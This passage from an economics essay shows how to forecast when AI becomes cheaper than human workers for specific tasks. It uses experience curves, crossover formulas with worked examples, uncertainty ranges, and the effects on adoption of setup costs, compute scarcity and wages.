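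This is a good reason not to fit a curve to one company's output. It's a weaker objection to a curve for the whole industry, since solar manufacturers also copied one another and bought the same equipment. In that case, though, Google's tokens are only a stand-in for the industry total, and the 50% in the table could change considerably if other companies' output grew at a different rate.

### The "Tiered Super-Moore" fit

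The best-known alternative to an experience curve for AI prices is a trend over time. Du sorts models into three tiers by price and market position and fits an exponential curve to each, using 62 prices from 2020 to 2026. In these fits, prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models, 1.55 years for mid-priced models and 3.59 years for flagships, which is equivalent to annual falls of 47%, 36% and 18%.

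Du calls the two faster trends "Super-Moore" because their prices halve in less than two years, the doubling time in Moore's law. But that doubling time is for transistor counts, and transistor prices halved every 1.4 years. Prices fell somewhat faster than that for economy models and slightly slower for mid-priced models.

The curves also fit badly. They explain 19% of the variation in prices for economy models, 31% for mid-priced models and only 3% for flagships. Du accepts that an exponential trend doesn't describe flagship prices and attributes this to the high prices of reasoning models.

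If a tier covers a fixed range of prices, that also limits how far prices within it can fall, because a model that becomes cheap enough moves to the tier below. Du's headline result, a 600-fold fall from GPT-3 in June 2020 to Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025, works out to a factor of 3.9 a year. Prices in the fastest-falling tier drop by a factor of only 1.9 a year. The headline rate is higher because it is measured from a model in the top tier to one in the bottom tier.

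Du doesn't seem to apply the price ranges consistently, either. The middle tier is supposed to cover $0.50 to $5 per million input tokens, but its fitted curve starts at about $61 and takes five and a half years to fall to $5. The half-life for the middle tier therefore describes a mixture of tiers.

The fit has no measure of output, so it can't give a learning rate. If cumulative tokens grew tenfold a year, the economy trend would imply a learning rate of 17% per doubling, but the quality of those tokens would be changing too. Du's trends are useful for estimating how list prices in a segment might move, but much less useful for predicting when a fixed task gets cheaper.

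### Projecting a slowdown

Even a rough experience curve can project how prices would change if output grew more slowly, which a calendar trend can't do.

Suppose Google's monthly volume stayed at its May 2026 level of 3.2 quadrillion tokens. Cumulative output would still rise, but by a smaller percentage each year. The next table starts from a 13-fold annual price fall. If output is the only cause, the learning rate is about 50%, meaning the price halves each time cumulative output doubles. The last column gives time and output equal weight, which is the average split Lafond and colleagues found for wartime production.

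| Year after monthly use stops growing | Growth in cumulative tokens | Price fall if only time matters | Price fall if only output matters | Price fall if each accounts for half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 3.1-fold | 13-fold | 3.1-fold | 6.3-fold |
| Second | 1.7-fold | 13-fold | 1.7-fold | 4.7-fold |
| Third | 1.4-fold | 13-fold | 1.4-fold | 4.3-fold |
| All three years | 7.2-fold | 2,200-fold | 7.2-fold | 125-fold |

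A complete stop is unlikely, but the table shows that the forecast depends heavily on what causes the fall. After three years, the calendar trend and the pure experience curve differ by a factor of about 300.

A more cautious approach is to use an experience curve only for chips, where the units match, and to keep a calendar trend for algorithms. If computing power sold grew 1.5-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold, the 26% learning rate implies that computing would get cheaper by a factor of 1.19 a year instead of 1.49. With algorithms still improving by a factor of 3.5 a year, the combined annual improvement would drop from 5.2-fold to 4.2-fold, and a tenfold fall in cost would take 19 months instead of 17. A chip shortage would therefore delay a crossover much more if it also slowed the research that improves algorithms.

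A drop in new data center construction may warn forecasters well before growth in computing capacity slows, because very large data centers take about two years to build, according to Epoch AI. The warning is less useful for forecasting token output, because better software can keep raising the number of tokens each chip produces.

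## Calculating a crossover date

A forecaster can calculate a crossover date in six steps:

1. Describe the task and what counts as an acceptable result, precisely enough that two reviewers would usually agree.
2. Find today's costs. Run AI on a sample of real jobs and record the computing cost of an attempt (c), the cost of checking it (r) and the share of attempts that succeed (p). Work out what a person costs for the same result (H).
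3. Decide whether AI can do the task yet. If it almost never succeeds, estimate when it will.
4. Choose an annual reduction factor (g) for computing that suits the task and the way the firm buys AI.
5. Calculate when computing will be cheap enough to leave room for checking and failures.
6. Repeat the calculation with faster and slower assumptions, and report the range.

If a person takes over whenever AI fails, trying AI first saves money once c + r is less than pH. The most a firm can afford to spend on computing for one attempt is therefore pH − r. Call this the computing allowance. The crossover comes when c has fallen to the allowance, after

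t = ln(c / (pH − r)) / ln(g)

years. If t is negative, the crossover has already happened. If the allowance is zero or less, there is no crossover date at any rate of decline, because checking costs at least as much as AI's successes save.

The three cases below use invented costs except where they name a source. Workers and checkers both cost $60 an hour.

### A task AI already does cheaply

Suppose a person takes 30 minutes to summarize a ten-page contract, so H is $30. An AI model reads 7,500 tokens and writes 1,000, including its reasoning. At Claude Fable 5.2's posted price, that costs 10 cents. If checking takes ten minutes and the model succeeds 80% of the time, the total is $0.10 + $10 + (0.2 × $30) = $16.10. That is 54% of the human cost, so the crossover has already happened.

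The computing allowance is $14, which is 140 times what the computing costs, so the choice of g makes no difference, but checking time matters. If a lawyer has to spend 25 minutes comparing every line of the summary with the contract, the total rises to $31.10 and the person is cheaper. Free computing would only lower the total to $31. A crossover would need a success rate above 84% or a quicker way to check, so the forecaster should try to predict the success rate and the checking time.

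The firm would save money by skipping the ten-minute check if a wrong summary cost it less than $80. But *The Headless Firm* (2026) argues that for actions such as executing contracts and settling payments, expected liability for errors is far larger than the computing cost and sets a permanent floor on the cost per task. If one accepted summary in 50 contains an error that costs $500, for example, liability adds $10 to the cost of each, and the cost ratio rises from 0.54 to 0.87. "Permanent" seems too strong, though, because expected liability is the chance of an error times the damage, and better models can reduce the chance.

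### A task AI does at ten times the human price

Suppose a person does a data analysis for $100, while an AI agent needs $1,000 of computing per attempt. The agent succeeds two-thirds of the time, and checking each attempt costs $20. To break even, the agent can use at most (2/3 × $100) − $20 = $46.67 of computing per attempt. The computing cost therefore has to fall about 21-fold, rather than the tenfold that would be enough if every attempt succeeded and needed no checking.

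| Annual fall in computing cost | Annual reduction factor | Crossover if computing is the only cost | Crossover with checking and failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 92% | 13 | 0.9 years | 1.2 years |
| 80% | 5 | 1.4 years | 1.9 years |
| 70% | 3.3 | 1.9 years | 2.5 years |
| 40% | 1.7 | 4.5 years | 6.0 years |

Counting from December 2026, the crossover comes between early 2028 and the end of 2032. The firm saves nothing on the crossover date. If computing gets five times cheaper every year, then one year after the crossover the total cost is $63, still above the $53.33 floor set by checking and failures.

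The forecaster can narrow the range by finding out how long AI has been able to do the task. If AI first met the standard this month and the price follows the slowdown that Roodman and Bye found, the crossover is about ten months away. If AI first met it two years ago, a factor of 4.7 is a better choice, and the crossover is two years away.

### A task AI can't do yet

For a task that AI can't yet do, the forecaster first has to estimate when a model will succeed. Suppose a software project takes a skilled person 216 hours, so H is $12,960. The project is eight times as long as the 27-hour time horizon that the best public models reached in November 2026 on METR's new tasks. Reaching 216 hours would take three doublings at the 3.6 months per doubling that Kinniment and colleagues report, so a model should have a 50% chance of success about 10.8 months later, in October 2027.

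This date depends on how METR measures progress. When METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The revision lowered the estimated time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper. Over three doublings the difference is only two months, but it is larger for longer tasks. A slowdown would change the date more. Time horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024, and at that pace the project would have to wait 23 months.

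A firm may also need a success rate above 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports very similar trends for the 50% and 80% time horizons, so a stricter standard delays the crossover date by a roughly constant amount. If, for illustration, the 80% horizon is a fifth as long as the 50% horizon, the delay is 8.4 months. METR also found that agents did substantially worse when graders judged their work as a whole than when it was scored automatically. A firm that judges work as a whole should start from a shorter horizon, and each halving of the horizon adds 3.6 months.

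The next input is the launch price, the computing cost of an attempt when a model first reaches the standard. Suppose checking the project takes 20 hours, or $1,200. With a 50% success rate, the computing allowance is $5,280. On METR's software tasks, successful runs near a model's time horizon typically cost about 3% of the human price, which here would be $389, far below the allowance. The crossover therefore comes as soon as the model can do the work, and its date depends entirely on capability, not on how fast prices fall.

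Epoch AI's hypothetical programming job is much more expensive at first, costing $50,000 at launch and $500 two years later. Epoch AI doesn't give a human cost, but if the job is this 216-hour project, the launch price is 9.5 times the allowance. If the price falls tenfold each year, the crossover comes almost 12 months after the first success, or about 1.9 years from now.

Epoch AI, however, assumes a system that does the job perfectly. If the system never failed and needed no checking, the wait after launch would be only seven months. In practice, its success rate would probably start low and rise as models improved, so the actual wait should fall between the two estimates.

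When the launch price is above the allowance, the wait for prices to fall can be longer than the wait for capability. If capability is 10.8 months away and prices fall by a factor of 13 a year, this happens when the launch price is more than 10 times the allowance. The threshold is 4.3 times the allowance if prices fall by a factor of 5 a year, and 1.6 times if they fall by a factor of 1.7. So a forecaster who expects prices to fall slowly needs a good estimate of the launch price, even if that price is likely to be close to what a person costs.

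### How wide the range becomes

The calculations so far treat g as known. Farmer and Lafond's rule for the variance of forecast errors shows how uncertain the date is when g comes from a short price record. For small samples, the full rule is

variance = K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (h + h²/m)

where K is the typical size of a price shock in one period, m is the number of past price changes and h is the number of periods ahead. With three annual changes, the rule divides by zero. Three changes are too few to show how erratic the price is. Quarterly prices over the same three years give 12 changes, and (m − 1)/(m − 3) is then only 1.22. Quarterly data can't make up for the short record, though. They give a better estimate of the shocks but no more information about the long-run trend.

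Suppose the computing cost in the data-analysis example has fallen fivefold a year for three years. At that rate, a curve that Farmer and Lafond fitted to their data gives a K of about 0.71 a year, or 0.36 a quarter. This may well be too low, since DNA sequencing improved more slowly yet had a K of 0.83 a year. The table shows the forecast with an error of one standard deviation on each side.

| Years ahead | Central forecast of computing cost per attempt | Typical error | Range |
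| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $200 | factor of 2.5 | $80 to $500 |
| 2 | $40 | factor of 4.3 | $9 to $170 |
| 3 | $8 | factor of 7 | $1 to $56 |
| 5 | $0.32 | factor of 18 | 2 cents to $6 |

The computing cost has a 10% chance of being below the $46.67 allowance after 1.1 years, a 50% chance after 1.9 years and a 90% chance after 3.6 years. Doubling the variance to match the errors that Farmer and Lafond found in their tests widens the 80% range to roughly one to five years. That is nearly as wide as the range produced by changing the annual factor from 13 to 1.7.

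Using an experience curve, which forecasts cost from cumulative output instead of time, wouldn't narrow the range. Lafond and colleagues show that the two methods have the same error variance if cumulative output grows at a steady rate. The experience curve does better only if output has grown unevenly, because that makes the effect of output on cost easier to measure.

### Which inputs matter most

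The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time. We start by assuming that the cost of computing falls fivefold each year. The first column of results shows today's cost ratio for the contract summary with a ten-minute check, and the others show the number of years until the crossover.

| Change | Contract summary (cost ratio) | Data analysis (years) | 216-hour project, $389 launch price (years) | 216-hour project, $50,000 launch price (years) |
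| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.54 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 2.3 |
| Success rate 20 points lower | 0.74 | 2.3 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Checking cost doubles | 0.87 | 2.3 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| Wages halve | 0.54 | 2.3 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Computing gets 13 times cheaper a year | 0.54 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Computing gets 1.7 times cheaper a year | 0.54 | 6.0 | 0.9 | 5.3 |
| Time horizons grow threefold a year | – | – | 1.9 | 3.3 |

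For the contract summary, checking cost matters most, followed by the success rate. Halving wages barely changes the summary's cost ratio, because the checker's pay falls along with the worker's. For the data analysis, the rate of decline matters most by far. For the long project with a low launch price, only the growth of time horizons changes the date. With a high launch price, the rate of decline matters more than the growth of time horizons, but a forecaster needs both.

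In the data-analysis case, doubling the checking cost from $20 to $40 delays the crossover by about four months, but at $60 per check the crossover is 3.1 years away, and above $66.67 it never happens. A forecaster should therefore calculate where the allowance reaches zero and estimate how close the real costs are to that point.

### Common errors

Most mistakes in crossover forecasts leave signs that a reader can look for:

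- Applying a per-token rate to a per-task cost. Suppose the price per token falls 40% a year while the number of tokens per task halves. The cost per task then falls 70%, so a tenfold gap closes in 1.9 years, not the 4.5 years that the token price suggests. The forecast will match the provider's price list but not the firm's bills.
- Counting only successful runs. If successful runs in the data-analysis example cost $1,000 but failed ones cost $2,000, the average attempt costs $1,333, and the crossover comes two months later at a factor of 5. The sign is that the estimated cost per attempt, multiplied by the number of attempts, comes to less than the total bill.
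- Using the rate for a new level of performance on an old one. Applying the initial factor of 75 to a two-year-old level puts the crossover for a tenfold gap about a year too early. Running the rate backward exposes the mistake, because it implies that the same result cost 5,625 times as much two years ago, which old bills can easily disprove.
- Treating a discount as a trend. Suppose a price falls fivefold in a year, but a temporary half-price offer accounts for a factor of two. If AI costs ten times as much as a person at the discounted price, the apparent trend puts the crossover 1.4 years away. Without the offer, the gap is twentyfold and the annual factor 2.5, so the wait is 3.3 years. One warning sign is a model that has several prices at once. Zhu found a model with three at its release: the developer's discounted launch price, the developer's price as recorded by an aggregator, and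 the prices that resellers charged.
- Ignoring checking. A forecast with this error has the total cost of AI heading toward zero, even for work that someone will have to read.
- Averaging costs across scenarios. Suppose a forecaster thinks annual factors of 13 and 1.7 are equally likely. After two years, a $1,000 attempt costs either $6 or $360, for an average of $183. That makes AI look much too expensive for the data analysis, although there is an even chance that it is already cheaper. It's better to report the probability of a crossover by each date.

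### Published forecasts

Few published forecasts give a task, a human cost and a date, so there is little record to judge. One early forecast came from ARC Prize, which runs a competition of visual puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that a preview of OpenAI's o3 solved 75.7% of the puzzles at about $27 each, while people charged about $5 per puzzle. ARC Prize expected AI to compete with people on cost "within a fairly short timeline".

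Including failed attempts, the cost of o3 was about $36 per solved puzzle, or seven times the human price. If the cost of the same performance falls by a factor of 13 per year from December 2024, it reaches the human price in September 2025. At a factor of 5 the crossover comes in March 2026, and at 1.7 in October 2028. The crossover has probably already happened, because the two faster rates come from studies of the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score, which is also the cost being forecast here. The $36 starting point is uncertain, however, because the model that ARC Prize tested was not the version of o3 that OpenAI later sold, and ARC Prize has revised the cost twice, using the prices of related models.

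The same test shows how high a launch price can be. With 172 times as much computing, o3 solved 87.5% of the puzzles at $4,560 per puzzle, about 1,000 times the human price per solved puzzle. Even if prices fall by a factor of 13 a year, a gap that large takes 2.7 years to close. If AI first manages a task through this kind of brute-force spending, the capability date is a poor predictor of the crossover date.

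Gartner (2026) forecast a crossover in the other direction. It predicted in January that by 2030 generative AI would cost more than $3 per customer-service problem resolved, more than many offshore workers cost. Gartner assumes that data centers will get more expensive, that AI companies will pursue profits and stop subsidizing customers, and that harder problems will require more tokens and expensive staff.

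It's too early to test the 2030 figure, but the evidence for these assumptions is mixed. Output from OpenAI's top model costs nearly three times as much per token as it did a year ago. But $3 buys six million output tokens from OpenAI's much cheaper GPT-6 Luna, far more than a customer-service conversation is likely to need. Anthropic's revenue also exceeds its total computing costs, so there is less subsidy to remove than Gartner's forecast suggests.

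The $3 figure is therefore plausible for a company that runs an expensive model through many steps or needs skilled staff to maintain the system. Routine questions seem unlikely to cost that much in computing. Gartner's unit, the cost per resolved problem, is sensible because it includes the cost of failures, which a price per conversation would leave out.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that better hardware cuts the cost of computing by a factor of about 1.5 a year and better algorithms by a factor of about 3, and rounds the combined factor down to 4. At that rate, a workload that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost about $15,000 in eight years and just under $1,000 in ten. If people could do the same work for $100,000, the crossover would come in 6.6 years.

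*From AGI to ASI* warns that costs may fall more slowly. If they fell by a factor of 3 a year instead of 4, the workload would cost about $17,000 after ten years instead of $1,000, and the crossover would take 8.4 years. If the fourfold rate came from only three years of quarterly prices, the variance rule would give a typical error of about 100-fold after ten years, so the $1,000 could be anything from about $10 to $100,000. The true uncertainty may be somewhat smaller because the record for hardware is longer, but the $1,000 figure is still too uncertain to plan around.

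## From lower cost to widespread use

A crossover date is the earliest date at which a firm can save money by giving a task to AI. Many firms will switch later, and some never will, because they first have to pay for setup and rearrange their work.

### Setup costs and the size of the firm

In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) found that only 23% of the wages paid for suitable vision tasks went to tasks worth automating. They asked people who knew each task how accurate a worker has to be. They then estimated the cost of building and running a vision system that accurate, and compared it with the wages the system would save a firm over five years. Vision tasks account for 1.6% of pay in US businesses outside farming, and those worth automating account for 0.4%.

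One study uses the example of a bakery with five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year. Checking ingredients takes up about 6% of a baker's job, so a camera system that did all of it would save about $14,000 a year. In the study's cheapest case, where data and computing are free and a small team does the engineering, a system costs $165,000 to build and $122,840 a year to maintain, so maintenance alone costs more than eight times what the bakery would save.

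At the study's 5% discount rate, a firm would need about 55 bakers for the cheapest system to pay for itself over five years. The study's standard engineering costs are $1,765,000 to build a system and $242,840 a year to maintain it. A firm would need about 220 bakers to recover those costs, not counting data and computing.

The median US employee works in a firm with 500 to 749 workers, which is too small for almost any of its vision tasks to be worth automating. Even if every firm could have the cheapest system, the share of pay for vision tasks that would be worth automating would rise only from 23% to 49%. Most of the cost of automating these tasks goes to engineers, and a forecast based on the price of computing would miss it.

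Svanberg and colleagues also projected how much vision work would be worth automating if the total cost of a system fell steadily from 2022. If the cost halved every year, tasks making up half of the pay for vision work would be worth automating by 2026, though people would still be cheaper for some tasks in 2042. If it fell by 10% a year, that share would still be below half in 2042.

In the projection, halving a system's cost every year for four years makes it 16 times cheaper but raises the share by only 27 percentage points. The share rises slowly because the wages a firm could save on a task range from under $1,000 to over $100 million, so each halving makes the system worth its cost for only the next group of firms and tasks. If the cost fell by 10% a year instead, the same 16-fold drop would take 26 years.

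The fast projection looks too optimistic so far. Li and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, put the share at about 11% in 2026, even after counting partial automation. That estimate gives no sign that the share has reached half. The drop from 23% doesn't mean that automation became less attractive, because the two estimates use different cost models.

Sharing systems across firms would make far more automation worthwhile than cheaper engineering would. If one system could do each task for the whole US economy, tasks accounting for 88% of the pay for vision work would already have been worth automating at the costs of the time. But a supplier has to persuade thousands of firms to buy the system, and many of them won't want to hand over the images needed to train it. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* therefore predicts two phases of automation. In the first, firms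 automate what is already worthwhile, causing considerable disruption. The second is slower and depends on new business models or large cost reductions.

Even the fast projection implies fairly gradual job losses. In its peak years, firms would automate 6% to 8% of pay for vision tasks annually. By comparison, US private employers eliminated about 11% of jobs each year from 2017 to 2019 and created slightly more.

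### How general models lower the barrier

Language models are closer to the shared system. One model can draft letters for a bakery and summarize contracts for a law firm without either business having to train it. Svanberg and colleagues point out that language skills carry over between settings better than vision skills do, and that firms often already have plenty of text in emails and customer chats. They still expect many firms to pay to adapt a model to specialized knowledge, such as details of their own products.

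*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee et al., 2026) tested 41 general models without such adaptation on 6,648 tasks from the US Labor Department's database of occupations. It included only tasks for which AI seemed likely to save at least 10% of a worker's time. People with experience of the work scored each answer from 1 to 9, based on how a manager would probably judge it. A score of 7 or more meant the answer was usable without edits.

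On average, 60% of the answers were usable, 50% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. The two-thirds success rate that Saccocio and Thompson report is for the most capable models. Success ranged from 50% for legal work to 69% for the written parts of installation, maintenance and repair work, such as reports.

A task that takes a person ten times as long had a success rate only about 6.6 percentage points lower, a much gentler decline than METR found for software and research tasks. One likely reason is that METR's tasks have a definite right answer, while a manager may accept many different versions of a memo. Mertens and colleagues also limited answers to 700 words, which may have left out the hardest parts of long jobs. If the gentle decline is real, many office tasks of very different lengths will reach the crossover at around the same time.

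The failure rate of the best models halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years, or falls by a factor of about 1.3 a year. The price of computing falls much faster, so the cost of redoing failed work will shrink much more slowly than the cost of tokens. If the trend continues, the best models will succeed on 88% to 97% of these tasks by 2030. Mertens and colleagues call this a fast scenario because growth in computing and algorithmic progress may slow.

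The tests also gave each model all the information it needed. In a firm, that information may be spread across several databases, known only to a colleague, or held in legally restricted files. Getting it to the model is now a large part of the setup cost.

Setup costs make the crossover happen at different times for different firms. In the data-analysis example from the previous section, a person costs $100 per task, checking and failures are included, and the price of computing falls fivefold a year. Suppose a firm must spend $10,000 on setup and switches only when a year's savings at current prices would cover that expense.

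| Analyses per year | Saving needed on each | Wait after the crossover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | $10 | 2 months |
| 300 | $33 | 9 months |
| 200 | $50 | No date |

The smallest firm never switches, because even free computing would save it only $46.67 per analysis. To switch, it would need cheaper setup, quicker checking or a model that fails less often. Forecasting for a whole industry therefore requires estimating how many firms do the task often enough to justify switching, as well as when AI becomes cheaper for the average firm.

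### How earlier technologies spread

Buyers of solar power and electric cars responded quickly to lower prices, but the old equipment stayed in use. During the 2010s, new solar farms became cheaper than new coal or gas plants in many sunny places. Solar supplied about 1% of the world's electricity in 2015 and about 7% in 2024, according to the energy research group Ember. One reason for the delay is that a new solar farm may cost less than building a new coal plant but not less than running one that is already paid for.

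Electric cars, including plug-in hybrids, went from about 4% of new cars sold worldwide in 2020 to more than 20% in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency. In China, where most electric cars on sale were by then cheaper than comparable gasoline cars, they made up almost half of sales. In the US, where they still cost more, they made up about a tenth. Electric cars were still only about 4% of all cars on the world's roads, because people keep cars for many years. Subsidies and regulation also affected these figures, so price alone doesn't explain the difference between countries.

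Factory electrification took longer because owners had to rethink the factory as well as replace the engine. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove all the machines through shafts and belts. Replacing the belts with wires and motors could save some energy, but the larger gains came later, when managers realized that machines no longer had to stand near a shaft and could be arranged to suit the flow of work. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne et al., 2025) uses this history, which the economic historian Paul David described in 1990, as an example of how an invention leads to further innovations.

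Thomas Edison's Pearl Street power station opened in New York in 1882, and the transmission line from Niagara Falls followed in 1896. In 1904, electric motors supplied a tenth of factory power, according to Esposito and Zhang. David found that the share was only slightly above half in the early 1920s, about four decades after the first power stations opened.

A firm can adopt AI software without waiting for old equipment to wear out. It can start renting a model today and cancel next month, and an improved version is available to every user at once. But the firm may still have to reorganize. Suppose an insurer takes ten days to settle a claim, including half an hour to write the decision. If AI writes the decision, the insurer saves half an hour of pay, but the customer still waits almost ten days. To save more, the insurer has to change who can approve a claim, which records the AI can read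 and who is responsible for its mistakes.

### Will AI spread faster?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think how quickly people and organizations can change will limit the pace of that transformation. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years unless regulators and companies find better ways to test drugs. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar case in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), comparing AI to electricity and the internet.

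Others expect much faster change. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) predicts that superhuman AI will have a greater impact over a decade than the Industrial Revolution did. According to Kapoor and colleagues, many heads of AI companies hold the broader view that superintelligence will overcome any obstacles to its use. There is a reasonable economic argument for a weaker version of this view. Capable AI could do much of the work of connecting itself to a firm's systems, which would lower setup costs, and new firms could organize themselves around AI from the start.

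Surveys of US workers give some support to the expectation of fast change. Esposito and Zhang compare generative AI with earlier technologies, measuring time from the first product that people could use.

| Technology | Counted from | Share of US workers using it on the job |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personal computer | 1977 | 25% after 7 years, 46% after 16 years |
| Internet | 1995 | 26% after 5 years, 42% after 6 years |
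| Generative AI | 2019 | 33% after 5 years, 45% after 7 years |

By this measure, AI has spread about as fast as the internet and much faster than the personal computer. However, the count for AI starts with GPT-2, an early language model that few people used at work. If the count starts with ChatGPT's release in November 2022 instead, AI took about three and a half years to reach 45%, less time than either the internet or the personal computer took.

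Firms are adopting AI more slowly than their workers are. In the US Census Bureau's survey, 17% of businesses with employees used AI for any purpose in November 2025, and 24% did in October 2026. If the share keeps growing by the same number of percentage points a year, half of firms will use AI by early 2030. If adoption follows an S-curve, as it often does, that could happen about a year earlier.

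In these figures, a firm that uses AI to write an occasional letter counts the same as one that has automated its accounts. Measures of deeper change have moved much less. Baily and colleagues cite a 2025 McKinsey survey in which more than 80% of firms using generative AI saw no tangible effect on their overall earnings. Esposito and Zhang found no clear difference in employment, up to early 2026, between industries more and less exposed to language models. However, one study they cite found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen 16% relative to other workers.

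Spending on AI is growing very quickly but is still small compared with pay. Anthropic and OpenAI had combined revenue of about $105 billion a year in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief*. Even if all of it came from the roughly 100 million knowledge workers in the US, it would be about $1,050 each, less than 1% of the roughly $120,000 a year it costs to employ the $60-an-hour worker in the earlier examples. But Li and Bye (2026) calculate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that the revenue of the leading developers will reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 if it keeps growing fivefold a year.

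So far, people have started using AI very quickly, while firms have reorganized slowly, much as Kapoor and colleagues would expect. This supports their view less than it seems to, because AI isn't yet cheaper for much of firms' work. A firm that hasn't automated a task may be slow to change, or it may have correctly concluded that a person still costs less. The best test would be to look at tasks for which AI clearly became cheaper than people two or three years ago. If people still do most of that work, organizational change is the bottleneck.

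New firms may speed up AI adoption less than one might hope. Esposito and Zhang cite studies that found 10% to 20% more new firms in the industries where AI is most useful to founders. But most people work for existing firms, and new firms take a long time to replace them. Even in the computer era, firms founded in 1978 or later had only 42% of US payroll jobs by 1998.

### Cheaper AI and total spending

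When AI gets cheaper, customers may spend more on it in total. If the price halves and they buy three times as much, their spending rises by 50%. Something similar is happening now. If the leading developers' revenue grows fivefold in a year while the price of a given result falls by a factor of 4.6 (the central assumption suggested earlier), customers are buying about 23 times as much AI work. Some of that growth comes from better models and greater familiarity rather than lower prices.

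Much of the extra work may be work nobody did before. A shop that would never pay someone $50 to read a week of customer comments might pay 50 cents for AI to do it. Growth in AI spending is therefore a poor measure of how many tasks have moved from people to AI.

The chips that companies are buying could support a very large amount of work. Epoch AI's researchers used the expected supply of high-bandwidth memory, the scarcest part of an AI chip, to estimate how many chips manufacturers can ship from 2025 through 2027. They then multiplied that by the number of AI agents each chip can run at once, which gave 30 to 170 million agents using the most capable models. Because agents can run around the clock, every day, those would work as many hours as about 140 to 720 million full-time employees. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents.

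These figures measure hours, not finished work. An agent may do in ten minutes what takes a person a day, or spend a day on something that a client rejects. Delays in building data centers could also leave chips unused.

Li and Bye calculate that if a fifth of this computing served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. That range is roughly proportional to the same research's estimate of 30 to 60 million agents for Claude Fable 5. If the revenue figures are based on that model, an hour of a top agent's time costs about $50 at list price, almost as much as the $60-an-hour worker. Whether the agent is cheaper per task depends on how much acceptable work it does in that hour.

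For comparison, 100 million US knowledge workers at $120,000 each would cost $12 trillion a year. Customers around the world would have to spend 22% to 44% of that amount on AI within a few years, which seems unlikely unless firms reorganize much faster than they have so far. If demand fell short, AI companies would probably cut prices to fill their spare capacity, so slow adoption could make AI cheaper than human labor sooner on the remaining tasks.

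### What happens when computing is scarce

The opposite could happen if demand grows faster than computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the number of tokens the world's chips could produce was growing 3.4-fold. More recent figures suggest a smaller gap. Google's token volume grew about sevenfold in the year to May 2026. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, by Epoch AI's Jason Li, reports that the capacity to run agents has grown faster than raw computing power, which rose 2.6-fold.

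The growth in tokens is also an uncertain guide to demand. Customers can use only as many tokens as providers have the capacity to produce, so tenfold growth in use must have come partly from smaller models, more efficient software or chips previously used for other work.

A shortage of computing capacity would affect agents most. Epoch AI estimates that the Nvidia Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce about 20 billion output tokens a second for short requests but only 500 million for requests with the long histories that agents build up. Firms need agents for most of the larger tasks where AI isn't yet cheaper than human labor.

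When computing is scarce, its price depends on what customers are willing to pay. A firm will pay up to the computing allowance, which is the wage AI saves after accounting for checking and failures. In the earlier example of a $100 task, an attempt uses $3 of computing, but the allowance is $46.67. A provider with no spare capacity and many such customers could charge more than 15 times what the computing costs.

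Competition for scarce computing can also keep AI from becoming cheaper than human labor for a task. Suppose providers can supply only 2,000 agent-hours, at a cost to them of $1 each. Software companies want 1,000 hours and would pay up to $50 for each, accountants want 1,000 and would pay up to $20, and shops want 1,000 and would pay up to $5. The price will settle between $5 and $20, because below that range buyers would want more hours than providers can supply, and above it some hours would go unsold. Shops would save money by using AI at $1 an hour, but at the market price they keep using people.

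A shortage therefore delays the switch to AI most for low-wage tasks. Epoch AI expects it to raise the price of the best models while ordinary users move to smaller ones, which are improving fast enough to match today's best models soon. High prices also encourage companies to build more capacity. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that the world's total AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a shortage may not last long unless demand keeps growing even faster.

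### How wages respond

AI may lower wages, which would make people cheaper relative to AI. Esposito and Zhang's model includes this effect along with the price of computing. In their model, review takes a fifth as long as the task, so a firm will pay up to 80% of an hour's wage for the computing to replace an hour of work.

Suppose the wage is $60 an hour and a unit of computing costs $1. AI is then cheaper for any one-hour task that needs up to 48 units. The table shows what happens when AI becomes 50% more efficient. That improvement and the 9% fall in wages come from Esposito and Zhang's simulation, but the 20% rise in the price of computing is invented.

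| Change | Tasks for which AI is cheaper |
| --- | --- |
| None | Up to 48 units |
| AI becomes 50% more efficient | Up to 72 units |
| Extra demand raises the price of computing by 20% | Up to 60 units |
| Wages fall by 9% | Up to 55 units |

In this example, higher computing prices and lower wages cancel almost three-quarters of the effect of better AI. The wage effect is temporary in the simulation. If the whole improvement arrives at once, paid hours fall by 4.6% and wages by 9%, because firms need less labor for their existing products and can't immediately sell more of them. Hours recover after about three years as firms expand and new products reach the market.

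If the same improvement spreads over seven years, closer to the pace at which firms have adopted AI so far, hours fall by at most about 0.2% and wages by at most about 0.1%. Esposito and Zhang say the employment data rule out the sudden case. The data fit the gradual case, but they would look the same if AI had no effect on employment.

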